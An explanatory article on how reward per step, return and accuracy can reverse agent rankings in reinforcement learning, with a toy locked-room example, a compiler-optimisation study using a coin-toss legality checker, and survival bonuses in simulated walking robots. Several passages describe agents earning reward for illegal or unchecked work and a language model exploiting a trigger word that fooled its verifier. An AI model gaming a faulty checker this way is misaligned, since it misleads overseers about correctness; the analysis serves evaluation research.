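# Why reward per step and task accuracy can disagree in reinforcement-learning evaluations

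## What the metrics count, and how they can rank agents in opposite orders

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes again. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Evaluators can then measure the agent's total reward, its reward per step (total reward divided by the number of actions), or its task accuracy (how often it did the job correctly). Sometimes two of these metrics rank the same agents in opposite orders, which is called a ranking reversal. An agent that acts at random can even rank first on one of the metrics.

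A stochastic policy draws its actions from a probability distribution, which training may have shaped. Testers often remove this randomness by always taking the action the agent rates highest, which is called greedy evaluation. A random policy also draws its actions by chance, but it ignores the observation. Researchers run it as a naive baseline to find out what score needs no skill. So when a random policy beats a trained one, either the training has failed or the score is measuring something other than skill. The second can happen even in a toy task with two policies.

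### Ten buttons and a door

Suppose an agent is in a locked room with ten buttons, one of which opens the door. The correct button changes at random after every press. A four-line notice on the wall gives the rule for working out the correct button, and the notice is new on each visit. Reading a line takes one step, and so does pressing a button. Opening the door earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward.

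The random policy presses one of the ten buttons at random at every step and never looks at the notice, so each step has a 0.1 probability of opening the door. The learned policy reads the notice's four lines and then presses the right button, so it always needs exactly 5 steps.

An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to success, failure or time limit. Here the limit is 10 steps. A time limit differs from an ending that is part of the task. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes a set of simulated walking and running tasks with a default limit of 1,000 steps, and in some of them the episode also ends if the character falls over. The fall is part of the task, while the step limit is a cutoff set by the experimenter. The distinction also matters in training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a small grid with two goals, and the agent learned to always head for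 the more rewarding one when the learning rule treated a time-out as an interruption, with more reward still to come, rather than as a real ending.

The return is the total reward in one episode. Task accuracy is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, usually called success rate when the task is to reach a goal. In the locked room, the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the average return equals the success rate, and any disagreement between accuracy and reward per step must come from dividing by steps. Return and success rate seldom match this neatly in real tasks. In *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two of the five experiments changed the reward function, which made rewards incomparable across experiments, so the study used success rate because it does not depend on the reward.

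Accuracy also depends on arbitrary choices, such as the step limit. With a limit of 4 steps, the learned policy would never get out of the room, and the random policy would get out 34.4% of the time.

### Two averages of the same episodes

"Reward per step" can mean two things. Let episode $i$ bring reward $R_i$ in $L_i$ steps, and let there be $n$ episodes. The pooled ratio divides all the reward by all the steps:

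$$\text{pooled ratio}=\frac{R_1+R_2+\dots+R_n}{L_1+L_2+\dots+L_n}.$$

The mean of episode ratios divides within each episode and averages afterwards:

$$\text{mean of episode ratios}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{R_1}{L_1}+\frac{R_2}{L_2}+\dots+\frac{R_n}{L_n}\right).$$

For the learned policy the choice makes no difference. Every episode brings 1 reward in 5 steps, and both averages are 0.20.

The random policy fails only if all ten presses miss, which has probability $0.9^{10}=0.349$, so it succeeds in 65.1% of episodes. Its episodes last 6.51 steps on average, which is the sum of the probabilities that each of the ten steps happens (1 for step 1, 0.9 for step 2, 0.81 for step 3, and so on). Over many episodes, the pooled ratio is therefore 0.651/6.51, or 0.10. The ratio is 0.10 under any time limit, because every press earns 0.1 of reward on average.

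For the mean of episode ratios, a success at step $k$ counts as $1/k$ and a failure counts as 0. The chance of succeeding at exactly step $k$ is $0.1\times 0.9^{k-1}$, which gives

$$0.1\cdot 1+0.09\cdot\tfrac12+0.081\cdot\tfrac13+\dots+0.0387\cdot\tfrac1{10}=0.235.$$

| Policy | Success rate | Pooled ratio | Mean of episode ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.1% | 0.10 | 0.235 |
| Learned | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

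One average puts the random policy at half the learned policy's score, and the other puts it ahead. A report that gave only "reward per step: 0.235 against 0.20" would contain no arithmetical error and would leave most readers with the wrong idea of which agent to use. (Leaving failures out of the average, instead of counting them as 0, would lift the random policy to 0.361.)

Statisticians have long known about this in other fields. In *Comparison of Two Common Estimators of the Ratio of the Means*, Qiao, Wood and colleagues (2006) point out that the pooled ratio is an average of the individual ratios, each weighted by its denominator. Here, a 10-step episode gets ten times the weight of a 1-step episode. The mean of episode ratios weights all episodes equally, so a few very short episodes, whose ratios are very large, can raise the mean.

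Their own data contain a reversal. They compared new rice varieties with a standard one in field trials across Jilin Province in China, expressing each yield as a percentage of the standard variety's yield at the same site. Averaging these percentages gave 105.8% for a variety called Yan 501 and 105.1% for Chang 90–40. Dividing each variety's total yield by the standard variety's total yield gave 102.5% for Yan 501 and 103.7% for Chang 90–40, which put Chang 90–40 ahead. Yan 501 had its best percentages at Tonghua and Changchun, where the standard variety yielded least and the denominators were therefore smallest. The two varieties were not grown at exactly the same sites, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but the reversal has the same cause as in the locked-room example.

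Qiao and colleagues favour the pooled version because its error as an estimate of the ratio of the two means shrinks to zero as the sample grows, while the error of the averaged ratios does not. They would accept averaged ratios only where the standard deviation of the denominators is under a fifth of their mean. Here the denominators are episode lengths, and under the random policy their standard deviation is about half their mean, well over that limit. The rule is only a rough guide here, because it assumes independent, normally distributed quantities, which rewards and episode lengths are not.

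The mean of episode ratios may still be useful for finding the reward rate in an episode picked at random, but it does not give the overall rate at which the agent earns reward. NIH's *Learn More about Ratios and Proportions*, a guide for dietary researchers, makes the same distinction for nutrients per 1,000 kilocalories. It says the pooled form is generally preferable for describing a population and that the two are "not measuring exactly the same thing", which seems right here too.

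### Lucky one-step episodes

The random policy opens the door on its first press in one episode out of ten. Each of those episodes scores 1, five times the learned policy's maximum, and together they contribute 0.100 of the random policy's 0.235 average. If they scored 0, that average would drop to 0.135 and the learned policy would lead again. All the episodes that finish in fewer than 5 steps, including those first-press successes, make up about a third of episodes and contribute 0.190 of the 0.235.

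When the random policy succeeds, it is only slightly faster than the learned policy, averaging 4.6 steps against 5. But averaging $1/k$ gives a different result from averaging $k$. Over those successful episodes, the random policy's average $1/k$ equals that of a policy that always finishes in 2.8 steps.

The time limit has little to do with it. Take the limit away, and let $p$ be the chance of success at each step. The mean of episode ratios is then

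$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,p(1-p)^{k-1}=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}=\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

The last step uses the standard series $\sum x^k/k=-\ln(1-x)$ with $x=1-p$. For $p=0.1$ the result is 0.256, and one-step episodes account for 0.100 of it. Even with a limit of 5 steps, the result is 0.203, which is higher than the learned policy's.

The mean of episode ratios overstates the true rate by a factor of $\ln(1/p)/(1-p)$, which is the formula divided by $p$. This factor is about 1.4 when $p$ is 0.5, 2.6 when $p$ is 0.1 and 4.7 when $p$ is 0.01, so it grows as the random policy gets worse. With no limit, a random policy with a 7% chance per step, which needs 14 steps on average, would tie with a learned policy that never needs more than 5.

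Each successful episode gives $1/k$ as an estimate of $p$, and an estimate from a single success is too high on average. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) gives the classical remedy, citing work by Haldane from 1945. The remedy is to continue until there are $r$ successes, at least two, and estimate $p$ as $(r-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of trials. This estimate is correct on average. With 100 successes in 1,000 presses, it is 0.099, close to the plain pooled ratio of 0.100. Averaging a hundred separate values of $1/k$ keeps the upward bias, and adding more episodes makes the average more precise without removing that bias.

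### Where reward per step is the right measure

In a continuing task, one with no natural end, reward per step is a legitimate objective and often the obvious one. For example, a program might decide which customers to admit to a bank of servers and collect a fee from each customer it admits. The task is never complete, and total reward grows for as long as the program runs, so the owner wants to know how fast the money comes in.

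*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a simulated robot that runs back and forth between two points. Each lap earns a reward of 1,000, less a small penalty for using large forces, and each episode ends after 1,000 steps. The best method completed about 9 laps and a rival about 6. The best method had learned to brake before each turning point, while the rival reached it at full speed and overshot. Reward per step captures that difference. Since every episode has the same length, the pooled ratio, the mean of episode ratios and the return must all rank the methods in the same order. *Dynamic Optimization and Learning for Renewal Systems* (2010) states the more general point for ratios of expected values: if the expected length is the same under every policy, only the numerator affects the ranking.

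The pooled ratio is also meaningful for tasks that end and then restart. *Reinforcement Learning algorithms for regret minimization in structured Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses the renewal-reward theorem, by which the long-run average reward equals the expected reward per episode divided by the expected episode length, as long as episodes are independent and identically distributed. If the locked room resets after each attempt and each agent stays in it for a day, the learned policy will open the door once every 5 steps on average and the random policy once every 10. Going by the mean of episode ratios, we would expect the random policy to open more doors, but it will open about half as many.

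*Reward Machines* also prefers reward per step because it is easier to interpret than a discounted score. Most training methods maximise a discounted return, in which a reward shrinks by a factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, for every step it takes to arrive. Suppose that an optimal policy finishes a task in 100 steps and a slightly worse one takes 104. Relative to the optimum, the worse policy's discounted score is $\gamma^4$, which is 0.66 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.41 for $\gamma=0.8$. Its reward per step is 0.96 of the optimum whatever $\gamma$ is, which is clearly easier to interpret. But both policies finish every time, so reward per step measures only their speed. The example doesn't cover the harder case of a fast policy that often fails.

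Discounting can reverse a ranking without any division. In the locked room with $\gamma=0.99$, the learned policy's expected discounted return is 0.96 and the random policy's is 0.63. With $\gamma=0.5$, the returns are 0.06 and 0.18, so the random policy scores higher, because a success on the fifth step is now worth very little. Few people would choose so low a value for a task like this one, but agents are often trained to maximise a different quantity from the one researchers report. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that results on Atari video games, a standard test bed, are usually reported as undiscounted reward per episode, although most of the agents optimise something else. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) argues that the average return researchers normally report is closer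 to average reward per step than to discounted reward, and treats this as a reason to train on average reward directly.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) prefer to give each agent a fixed number of steps rather than episodes when measuring how well it performs while learning, because one agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode while another finds the goal in 100. If they were compared by episode, the first agent would seem to have learned much faster by its second attempt only because it had had far more practice. A fixed number of steps also gives every agent the same denominator, so total reward and the pooled ratio always rank agents in the same order. In 1,000 steps, the learned policy opens the door 200 times, while the random policy opens it about 100 times and runs out of time on about 54 other attempts.

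### The condition for a reversal

If a metric gives the same credit for every correct completion, gives no credit for anything else, and weights all episodes equally, it equals accuracy multiplied by a constant and ranks agents exactly as accuracy does. A metric can reverse that ranking only if it rewards something other than correct completion or weights episodes unequally.

Differences in speed can also make the two metrics disagree. When success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the pooled ratio equals accuracy divided by average episode length. It ranks two agents in the opposite order from accuracy whenever the more accurate agent's episodes are longer by a larger factor than its accuracy is higher. So the pooled ratio, which ranked the policies correctly in the locked room, won't always do so. If the time limit rises to 20 steps and the notice has eleven lines, the learned policy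 needs 12 steps. It still succeeds every time, but its pooled ratio is 0.083. The random policy now succeeds 87.8% of the time and still scores 0.10. The random policy is better if the room resets at once and only the number of opened doors matters, but not if each episode is a patient or a question that someone needs answered.

Failure in the locked room also carries a heavy penalty, because a failed attempt always uses all the allowed steps. In a task where an agent can fail early, this penalty disappears. For example, an agent that guesses immediately and is right a quarter of the time has a pooled ratio of 0.25, which is higher than the learned policy's 0.20, even though its accuracy is only 25%.

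Unequal weighting can also be harder to notice. To draw learning curves, Patterson and colleagues assign each step its episode's return and then average over the steps, so longer episodes count for more. This suits their purpose of measuring performance during learning, but the average is different from accuracy. Applied to successes in the locked room, it would give the random policy 46.5% instead of its success rate of 65.1%, because its failures are its longest episodes. Leaving a task out is also unequal weighting, since it gives that task a weight of zero. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* compared two well-known learning algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of the Atari games and found that their ranking can change dramatically with the subset.

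One response is to combine several measures. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, warns that mean reward may not identify the best algorithm, since actions can earn high reward in the short term and low reward later. It ranks algorithms by a composite of five measures, including how much of the range of possible situations the agent has visited. This may well be an improvement for epidemics, but much of the difficulty remains, because the ranking depends on how the measures are weighted and the coverage measure again rewards something other than doing the job.

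Reversals that favour random agents have several causes. A faulty reward is given for something that only looks like progress, such as each step a simulated robot survives. A small denominator turns a quick guess into a high rate. When researchers use records of other people's decisions to estimate how a random policy would have performed, a poor estimator can attribute results to the policy that it never produced. When information is hidden, an agent that cannot tell two situations apart may repeat the same mistake for ever, and acting at random can then really be better. Over many attempts, a small chance of success on each one adds up to a large chance of succeeding at least once, which is a real gain if somebody can recognise the success.

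## Compiler optimisation: a random legality check that earns more reward than a learned one

In the locked room, the agent earned a reward only when the door opened. Many training set-ups rely on a checker, and a faulty one can reward the agent for incorrect work. In *A Deep Learning Model for Predicting Transformation Legality*, Tiwari, Hakimi and Baghdadi (2025) trained three agents to speed up computer programs, each with a different checker. The agent whose checker was a coin toss earned more reward in training than the agent whose checker was right about nine times in ten, but it did much worse on test programs. All three agents had learned policies, and the coin toss affected only the checking.

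### What makes a transformation legal

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and can rearrange the code to make it run faster. Heavy numerical programs spend most of their running time in loops, which repeat the same steps on many pieces of data. The agents could choose from six loop transformations: swapping two nested loops, running a loop backwards, slanting the order in which nested loops go through their data (skewing), working through the data in small blocks (tiling), writing out several repetitions at once (unrolling), and sharing the repetitions among processor cores (parallelisation).

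A transformation is legal if the program still produces the same result. In *A Reinforcement Learning Environment for Polyhedral Optimizations*, Brauckmann, Goens and Castrillon (2021) use the example of multiplying a matrix by a vector. For each row, the program sets a total to zero and then adds products to it one by one. It can handle the rows in any order, since they don't affect each other, but it must set each row's total to zero before adding to it. If the zeroing came last, every answer would be 0. Sharing one row's additions among several cores might well make the program faster, but it is illegal because two cores could read the same running total and one would then overwrite the other's addition, making the answer wrong.

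Exact dependence analysis finds each pair of steps that use the same memory location, where at least one step writes to it, and checks that the pair stays in its original order. This is slow because the running time can grow exponentially with program size. The analysis took up about 30% of the training time, and a full training run often lasts weeks. Brauckmann and colleagues avoided the problem by building a search space that contains only legal orders. Tiwari and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict legality.

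### The three checkers and the reward

The network takes a program and a list of transformations and predicts whether applying them would be legal. It learned from 5.8 million examples labelled by exact analysis. On 1.21 million test examples, 92% of the cases it classified as legal were legal (a precision of 0.92), and it recognised 90% of the legal cases (a recall of 0.90). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.91. These figures imply that it accepted about 9% of the illegal examples. A coin toss would accept half of the legal examples and half of the illegal ones, for an F1 score of about 0.51.

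The three agents trained for 24 hours on about 25,000 synthetic programs, one using exact analysis to check legality, one using the network and one using the coin toss. Each agent earned reward for making programs faster and lost reward for any transformation that its checker judged illegal. The paper gives neither the reward formula nor the size of the penalty. *Pearl* (Lamouri, Aouadj and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar agent from the same laboratory that earns the base-4 logarithm of the speed-up, so doubling a program's speed earns 0.5 and quadrupling it earns 1. With logarithms, rewards add up when successive speed-ups multiply. Pearl doesn't apply illegal transformations, and they earn 0 rather than a penalty.

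The coin-toss agent earned a mean reward comparable to the exact-analysis agent's, though it fluctuated more. The network's agent earned less than both. The paper doesn't specify whether the mean is over steps or episodes, but the main problem is that the rewards themselves are unreliable.

Training took less time and computation with the network. Its agent completed 1.182 million steps in the 24 hours, against 0.638 million with exact analysis, and used under 20% of the processor capacity on average instead of nearly all of it. Its reward levelled off after about 5 hours instead of 9. If the steps were spread evenly over the day, both agents had taken about 240,000 steps when their rewards levelled off, so the network seems to have made each step faster without changing how many the agent needed.

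### How a coin toss can match exact analysis

When a checker accepts a transformation, the system applies it, runs the new program and times it. The timing doesn't show whether the answer is right, so an illegal transformation that the checker accepts earns reward for its apparent speed-up. That speed-up can be large. In *A Data-driven Analysis of Code Optimizations*, Hakimi and Baghdadi (2025) found that parallelising one of the outermost 30% of loops gave speed-ups above 5 on average. Parallelising a loop can save time even when it is unsafe to do so.

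The invented example below uses Pearl's logarithmic reward, adds a penalty of 0.5 for anything judged illegal, and assumes the agent tries each transformation equally often. The network's only mistake is blocking the legal tiling. The coin-toss column gives the average over many tosses.

| Invented transformation | Legal? | Measured speed-up | Reward, exact analysis | Reward, network | Reward, coin toss |
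|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile two loops | Yes | 2× | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Parallelise an outer loop | Yes | 8× | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Parallelise a loop whose repetitions depend on each other | No | 8× | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Swap two loops whose order matters | No | 2× | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Mean reward** | | | **0.25** | **0** | **0.25** |

The coin toss blocks half of the legal attempts, which lowers its mean reward, but it also accepts half of the illegal ones, which raises the mean by the same amount. The network is right about three out of four transformations but has the lowest mean, because its only mistake reduces its reward. Without the penalty, the means would be 0.5, 0.375 and 0.5, so the network's would still be the lowest.

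The coin-toss column also shows why the resulting agent might perform poorly. The illegal parallelisation earns as much as the legal one and more than the legal tiling, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

Tiwari and colleagues give much the same explanation. They believe that the coin toss sometimes lets the agent follow sequences that earn very high reward, regardless of legality, and that the agent using the network earned less because the network mistook legal transformations for illegal ones. They didn't test either idea, and the second can't fully explain the difference, because a coin toss blocks legal transformations five times as often as the network did on its test set.

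Accepting illegal transformations must therefore have made up the difference for the coin toss. But the network also accepted about 9% of illegal examples, nearly the same as the 10% of legal ones it blocked. If its mistakes were spread evenly over profitable and unprofitable transformations, they would roughly cancel out whenever the coin toss's did, and its agent would earn only slightly less than the exact-analysis agent. The table shows a larger gap because it gives the network a mistake in only one direction. In the real study, the network may have blocked especially profitable legal transformations, or made more mistakes on the agent's choices than on the test set. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers for language models, Gupta and Joshi (2026) warn that error rates measured on a fixed set of outputs can change as the agent learns.

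The agents' choices change during training too. In the example, an agent trained with exact analysis would soon settle on the legal parallelisation and earn 1.5 each time, while the coin-toss agent would average 0.5 from either parallelisation. To earn as much, the coin-toss agent would need to find illegal transformations with much larger apparent speed-ups. That is possible, but the study doesn't show that it happened. The direct test would be to rescore the coin-toss agent's training choices with exact analysis and see how much of its reward came from illegal transformations. Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend reporting a trusted reward beside the training reward.

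### The test on Polybench

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, "a higher reward in training does not mean a better agent". They suggest that performance on benchmarks may be a better guide, and they tested all three agents on one such benchmark, Polybench, a standard set of 30 small programs from areas such as linear algebra and physical simulation. The agents had trained on randomly generated programs, so these were new to them.

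| Checker used in training | Mean training reward | Speed-up on Polybench, relative to exact analysis | Illegal transformations tried on Polybench | Search time, relative to exact analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact analysis | Comparable to coin toss | 1 | 708 | 1 |
| Network | Lowest | 0.96 | 884 | 1.2 |
| Coin toss | Comparable to exact analysis | 0.62 | 1,263 | 2.3 |

The speed-ups are geometric means, which *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) describes as standard for ratios because they weight relative improvements equally. If one program runs twice as fast and another half as fast, the geometric mean is 1 and the ordinary average is 1.25. The geometric mean also corresponds to Pearl's logarithmic reward. In those units, the coin-toss agent's speed-up on Polybench is about 0.34 below the exact-analysis agent's, and the network agent's is only 0.03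 below. A reward that counted only legal speed-ups would have clearly separated the agents on these programs.

The coin-toss agent tried more illegal transformations than the exact-analysis agent on 29 of the 30 programs. It did find a faster version of 2mm, a program that multiplies matrices, and roughly matched the network's agent on three others. But the overall difference is large, and the ranking reversal between the coin toss and the network seems fairly reliable.

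The 4% gap between the network and exact analysis is less certain. The paper doesn't report how many training runs each agent had, so the gap could partly reflect chance. Each agent also had the same number of hours, which let the network's agent take almost twice as many steps. That is a fair comparison for anyone choosing a method to use in a fixed amount of time, but it doesn't show how much the network's mistakes would lower performance over an equal number of steps. The study also didn't test an untrained agent, so we can't tell how much the coin-toss agent had learned, if anything.

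### What an agent can learn from a faulty checker

Developers train language models in a similar way, using an automatic checker to test whether each answer is right. Some also reward speed. In *Dr. Kernel*, for example, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for writing fast code for graphics processors only if the code passes a correctness check.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the simplest case, where the reward is 1 if the checker accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer then earns the true-positive rate (TPR) on average, which is the share of correct answers the checker accepts. A wrong answer earns the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts. The reward for being correct is the difference:

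$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}.$$

In their model, accuracy improves when $J$ is above 0, drifts when it is 0 and gets worse when it is below 0. They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model to write Python code. Calculated from the test-set figures, $J$ is about 0.81 for the legality network, 1 for exact analysis and 0 for the coin toss. The agent therefore learns nothing about legality from the coin toss, although it can still learn which transformations look fast.

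The theory may also explain why the network's agent did nearly as well as the exact-analysis agent on Polybench, since a positive $J$ below 1 mostly slows learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a language model on programming problems while randomly reversing test results, then scored it with error-free tests. In their main experiment, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result at the noise rates they tried up to 20%, fell by 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval at 20% noise includes a loss of 2.9 points.

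Errors that an agent can exploit are more dangerous than random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the word "python" could trigger a false acceptance, and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In the compiler study, the agent couldn't influence the random checker's decisions, but it could choose what to submit. Because the reward grew with apparent speed, an illegal transformation with a large enough speed-up could be worth trying even if the checker accepted it only half the time.

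A checker can also inflate training reward without making the agent much worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on the same 250 programming tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred per task. The weaker tests raised training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the answers they wrongly accepted contained real bugs. On new tasks scored with the larger test set, the two copies differed by only 0.20 points. The wrong answers were mostly mistakes the model already made before training, and they didn't become more common. So inflated reward alone doesn't show that an agent is worse, and only a separate test could distinguish this case from the coin-toss agent's.

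That test has to use problems the agent hasn't already seen. Gupta and Joshi report that training one language model with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest more than half the time. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains.

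## Simulated robots: reward for every step survived

The compiler agents earned reward for incorrect work because their checkers made mistakes. The standard walking tasks for simulated robots calculate reward correctly, but much of it is for staying upright rather than for walking, so a robot can earn a high return without going anywhere. However, dividing the return by the number of steps lets a robot that collapses immediately score nearly as well as one that keeps its balance.

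### The walking reward

Gymnasium is a widely used library of reinforcement-learning tasks, and its walking robots run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Gymnasium's *Hopper* is a single leg that has to hop forward, its *Walker2D* has two legs, and its *Humanoid* is a three-dimensional figure with 17 powered joints. At each step the agent chooses a turning force $a_i$ for each joint and earns

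$$r=b+w\,v-c\,(a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots).$$

Here $b$ is a fixed survival bonus for not having fallen, $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second, and the last term penalizes large forces. The Humanoid also loses a little reward for hard contacts.

| Task | Bonus $b$ | Speed weight $w$ | Control weight $c$ | Length of a step | Episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 s | torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts 0.2 radians |
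| Walker2D | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.008 s | torso leaves the range 0.8–2 m or tilts more than 1 radian |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.015 s | torso leaves the range 1–2 m |

All three tasks have a limit of 1,000 steps. The control penalty is small, at most 0.006 per step for Walker2D and 0.27 for the Humanoid, so nearly all the reward comes from the bonus and from speed. Hopper and Walker2D earn as much from speed as from the bonus when they move at 1 metre per second, a slow walk, but the Humanoid would have to run at 4 metres per second to do so.

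*HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots from human motion, includes a constant survival reward to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. Without it, a robot whose penalties outweighed its reward for speed could improve its return by falling over immediately. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that designers end the episode at a fall because a robot might otherwise walk perfectly for ten seconds and then thrash on the ground, and the penalties for thrashing would count against the good walking.

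The bonus also has to suit the robot's body. *PhySA* (2026) carried over a rule that gave the bonus while the robot's height was at least 1.1 metres, but its robot, the Unitree G1, has a standing height of only 0.793 metres. The G1 never received the bonus and lost 10 points at every step. If episodes end at a fall, a rule like that makes falling quickly the best policy. With a threshold of 0.61 metres, the robot received the bonus 94.1% of the time, but the smoother movement the study was trying to reproduce still didn't appear.

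### Standing still for 5,000 points

A Humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, less a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) pointed this out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* and added that a robot that falls forward at the very end earns more than 5,000.

Suppose another Humanoid walks at 2 metres per second and incurs a control penalty of 0.1, so it earns 7.4 points per step. If it falls after 600 steps, it has walked 18 metres and its return is 4,440, lower than the return for standing still. It would have to stay up for 676 steps to overtake the motionless robot on return. The walking robot is still ahead on reward per step, by 7.4 to 5. Only this robot has learned anything about walking, though neither has achieved Gymnasium's stated goal of walking forward as fast as possible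 without falling over.

The problem is much smaller for Hopper. At the same speed, it earns about 3 points per step, so after 334 steps it has earned more than a motionless Hopper earns in a full episode.

Researchers often report how much training an agent needs before its return passes a threshold. For the Humanoid, earlier studies used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280. A robot could pass 2,500 by standing still for half the episode. Mania and colleagues didn't think these thresholds were meaningful for walking and used 6,000 instead. With the current coefficients, a robot must average at least 0.8 metres per second over a full episode to reach 6,000.

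Even above that threshold, some of their trained robots hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. In a 2018 blog post about the work, Recht showed four gaits that reached 6,000 and thought none looked particularly realistic. He described the best one, with a return of 11,600, as "a very goofy gait that might not work in reality". A high return meant the robot covered ground in the simulator, which the reward measures, but it was weak evidence that a real robot could walk that way.

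### How dividing by steps hides a fall

*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists returns on these tasks for a random policy and for TD3, a standard learning algorithm. On the Humanoid, the random policy averages 120 and TD3 averages 5,165, or 43 times as much.

The list doesn't give episode lengths, but the reward formula allows a fair estimate for the random policy. Random joint forces cost about 0.09 per step, so a robot that flails without moving forward earns about 4.91 per step. At that rate, 120 points take about 25 steps, or 0.4 seconds. This is physically plausible, since the torso starts at a height of 1.4 metres and an object in free fall would take 19 steps to drop to the 1-metre cutoff. (The scores come from the previous version of the task, which left out the contact penalty and also paid the bonus on the step when the robot fell.)

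If TD3's robot always reached the time limit, its reward per step was 5.17, only about 5% higher than the random policy's. A random policy would match that if its robot happened to topple forward by about 7 centimetres. The pooled ratio and the mean of episode ratios are similar here because almost every step is worth about 5 points.

TD3's return is hard to interpret too. If its robot stayed up for the full 1,000 steps, it moved slowly, at no more than 0.35 metres per second. If it walked faster, it must have fallen before the 1,000 steps were up. Without the episode length, we can't tell which happened from either the return or the reward per step.

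*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same TD3 score and adds scores for other algorithms, all after a million training steps. PPO, another standard algorithm, averaged 477. Unless its robot moved backwards, it can't have stayed up for much more than 100 steps, or 1.5 seconds, yet its reward per step must also have been around 5 or higher. CrossQ averaged 10,480, which would require a speed of about 4.5 metres per second for the whole episode. Its total score is 87 times the random policy's, but its reward per step is only about twice as high.

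Hopper and Walker2D have measured episode lengths. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) gives the number of episodes, total steps and average return in a standard collection of recorded runs. The "expert" runs come from fully trained agents and the "medium" runs from agents that performed about half as well. The last column shows the pooled ratio for these four agents.

| Robot | Agent | Average return | Average steps per episode | Reward per step |
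|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Random | 120 | about 25 (estimated) | 4.9 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | 5,165 | 1,000 (assumed) | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | CrossQ | 10,480 | 1,000 (assumed) | 10.5 |
| Hopper | Medium | 1,422 | 457 | 3.1 |
| Hopper | Expert | 3,511 | 973 | 3.6 |
| Walker2D | Medium | 2,852 | 840 | 3.4 |
| Walker2D | Expert | 4,921 | 999 | 4.9 |

The medium Hopper usually falls less than halfway through the episode, while the expert nearly always reaches the end. The expert's return is 2.5 times as high, but its reward per step is only 16% higher. Most of the difference in return comes from how long each stays up, and dividing by steps removes that effect.

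A random policy doesn't always benefit this much. On Walker2D, its average return is only 2.8. The robot can hardly have fallen within three steps (0.024 seconds), so it must have drifted backwards, which offset most of its survival bonus. Its reward per step is therefore close to 0, far below that of either trained agent. The random policy looks best on the Humanoid, where the bonus is so large that the direction of movement hardly affects the reward.

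One simple remedy is to divide every return by the same number of steps. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores humanoid robots over a fixed period and counts every step after a fall as 0. Scored this way over 1,000 steps, the random Humanoid would earn 0.12 per step and TD3 would still earn 5.17. The paper also reports the fall rate, so readers can see whether a low score came from falling or from poor walking.

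### Random search is a way of learning

Mania and colleagues trained their robots by random search. They used simple policies in which the force at each joint was a weighted sum of the observations. Training started with every weight at 0. In each round, the program picked some random directions in which to change the weights, tried a small step forwards and backwards along each one, and ran an episode with each version. It then moved the weights towards the versions with higher returns. The search for good weights was random, but once the weights were fixed, the policy always responded to the same observation with the same action.

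The survival bonus interfered with this search, which kept finding policies that stood still for a thousand steps. Small changes to such a policy were likely to make the robot fall and lose most of its bonus. The researchers therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when evaluating the finished policies. With this change and some refinements to the search, the Humanoid reached average returns above 11,500, the highest reported at the time. The researchers suspected that the designers had added the bonus to help stochastic policies, which make balancing harder by keeping the robot constantly moving.

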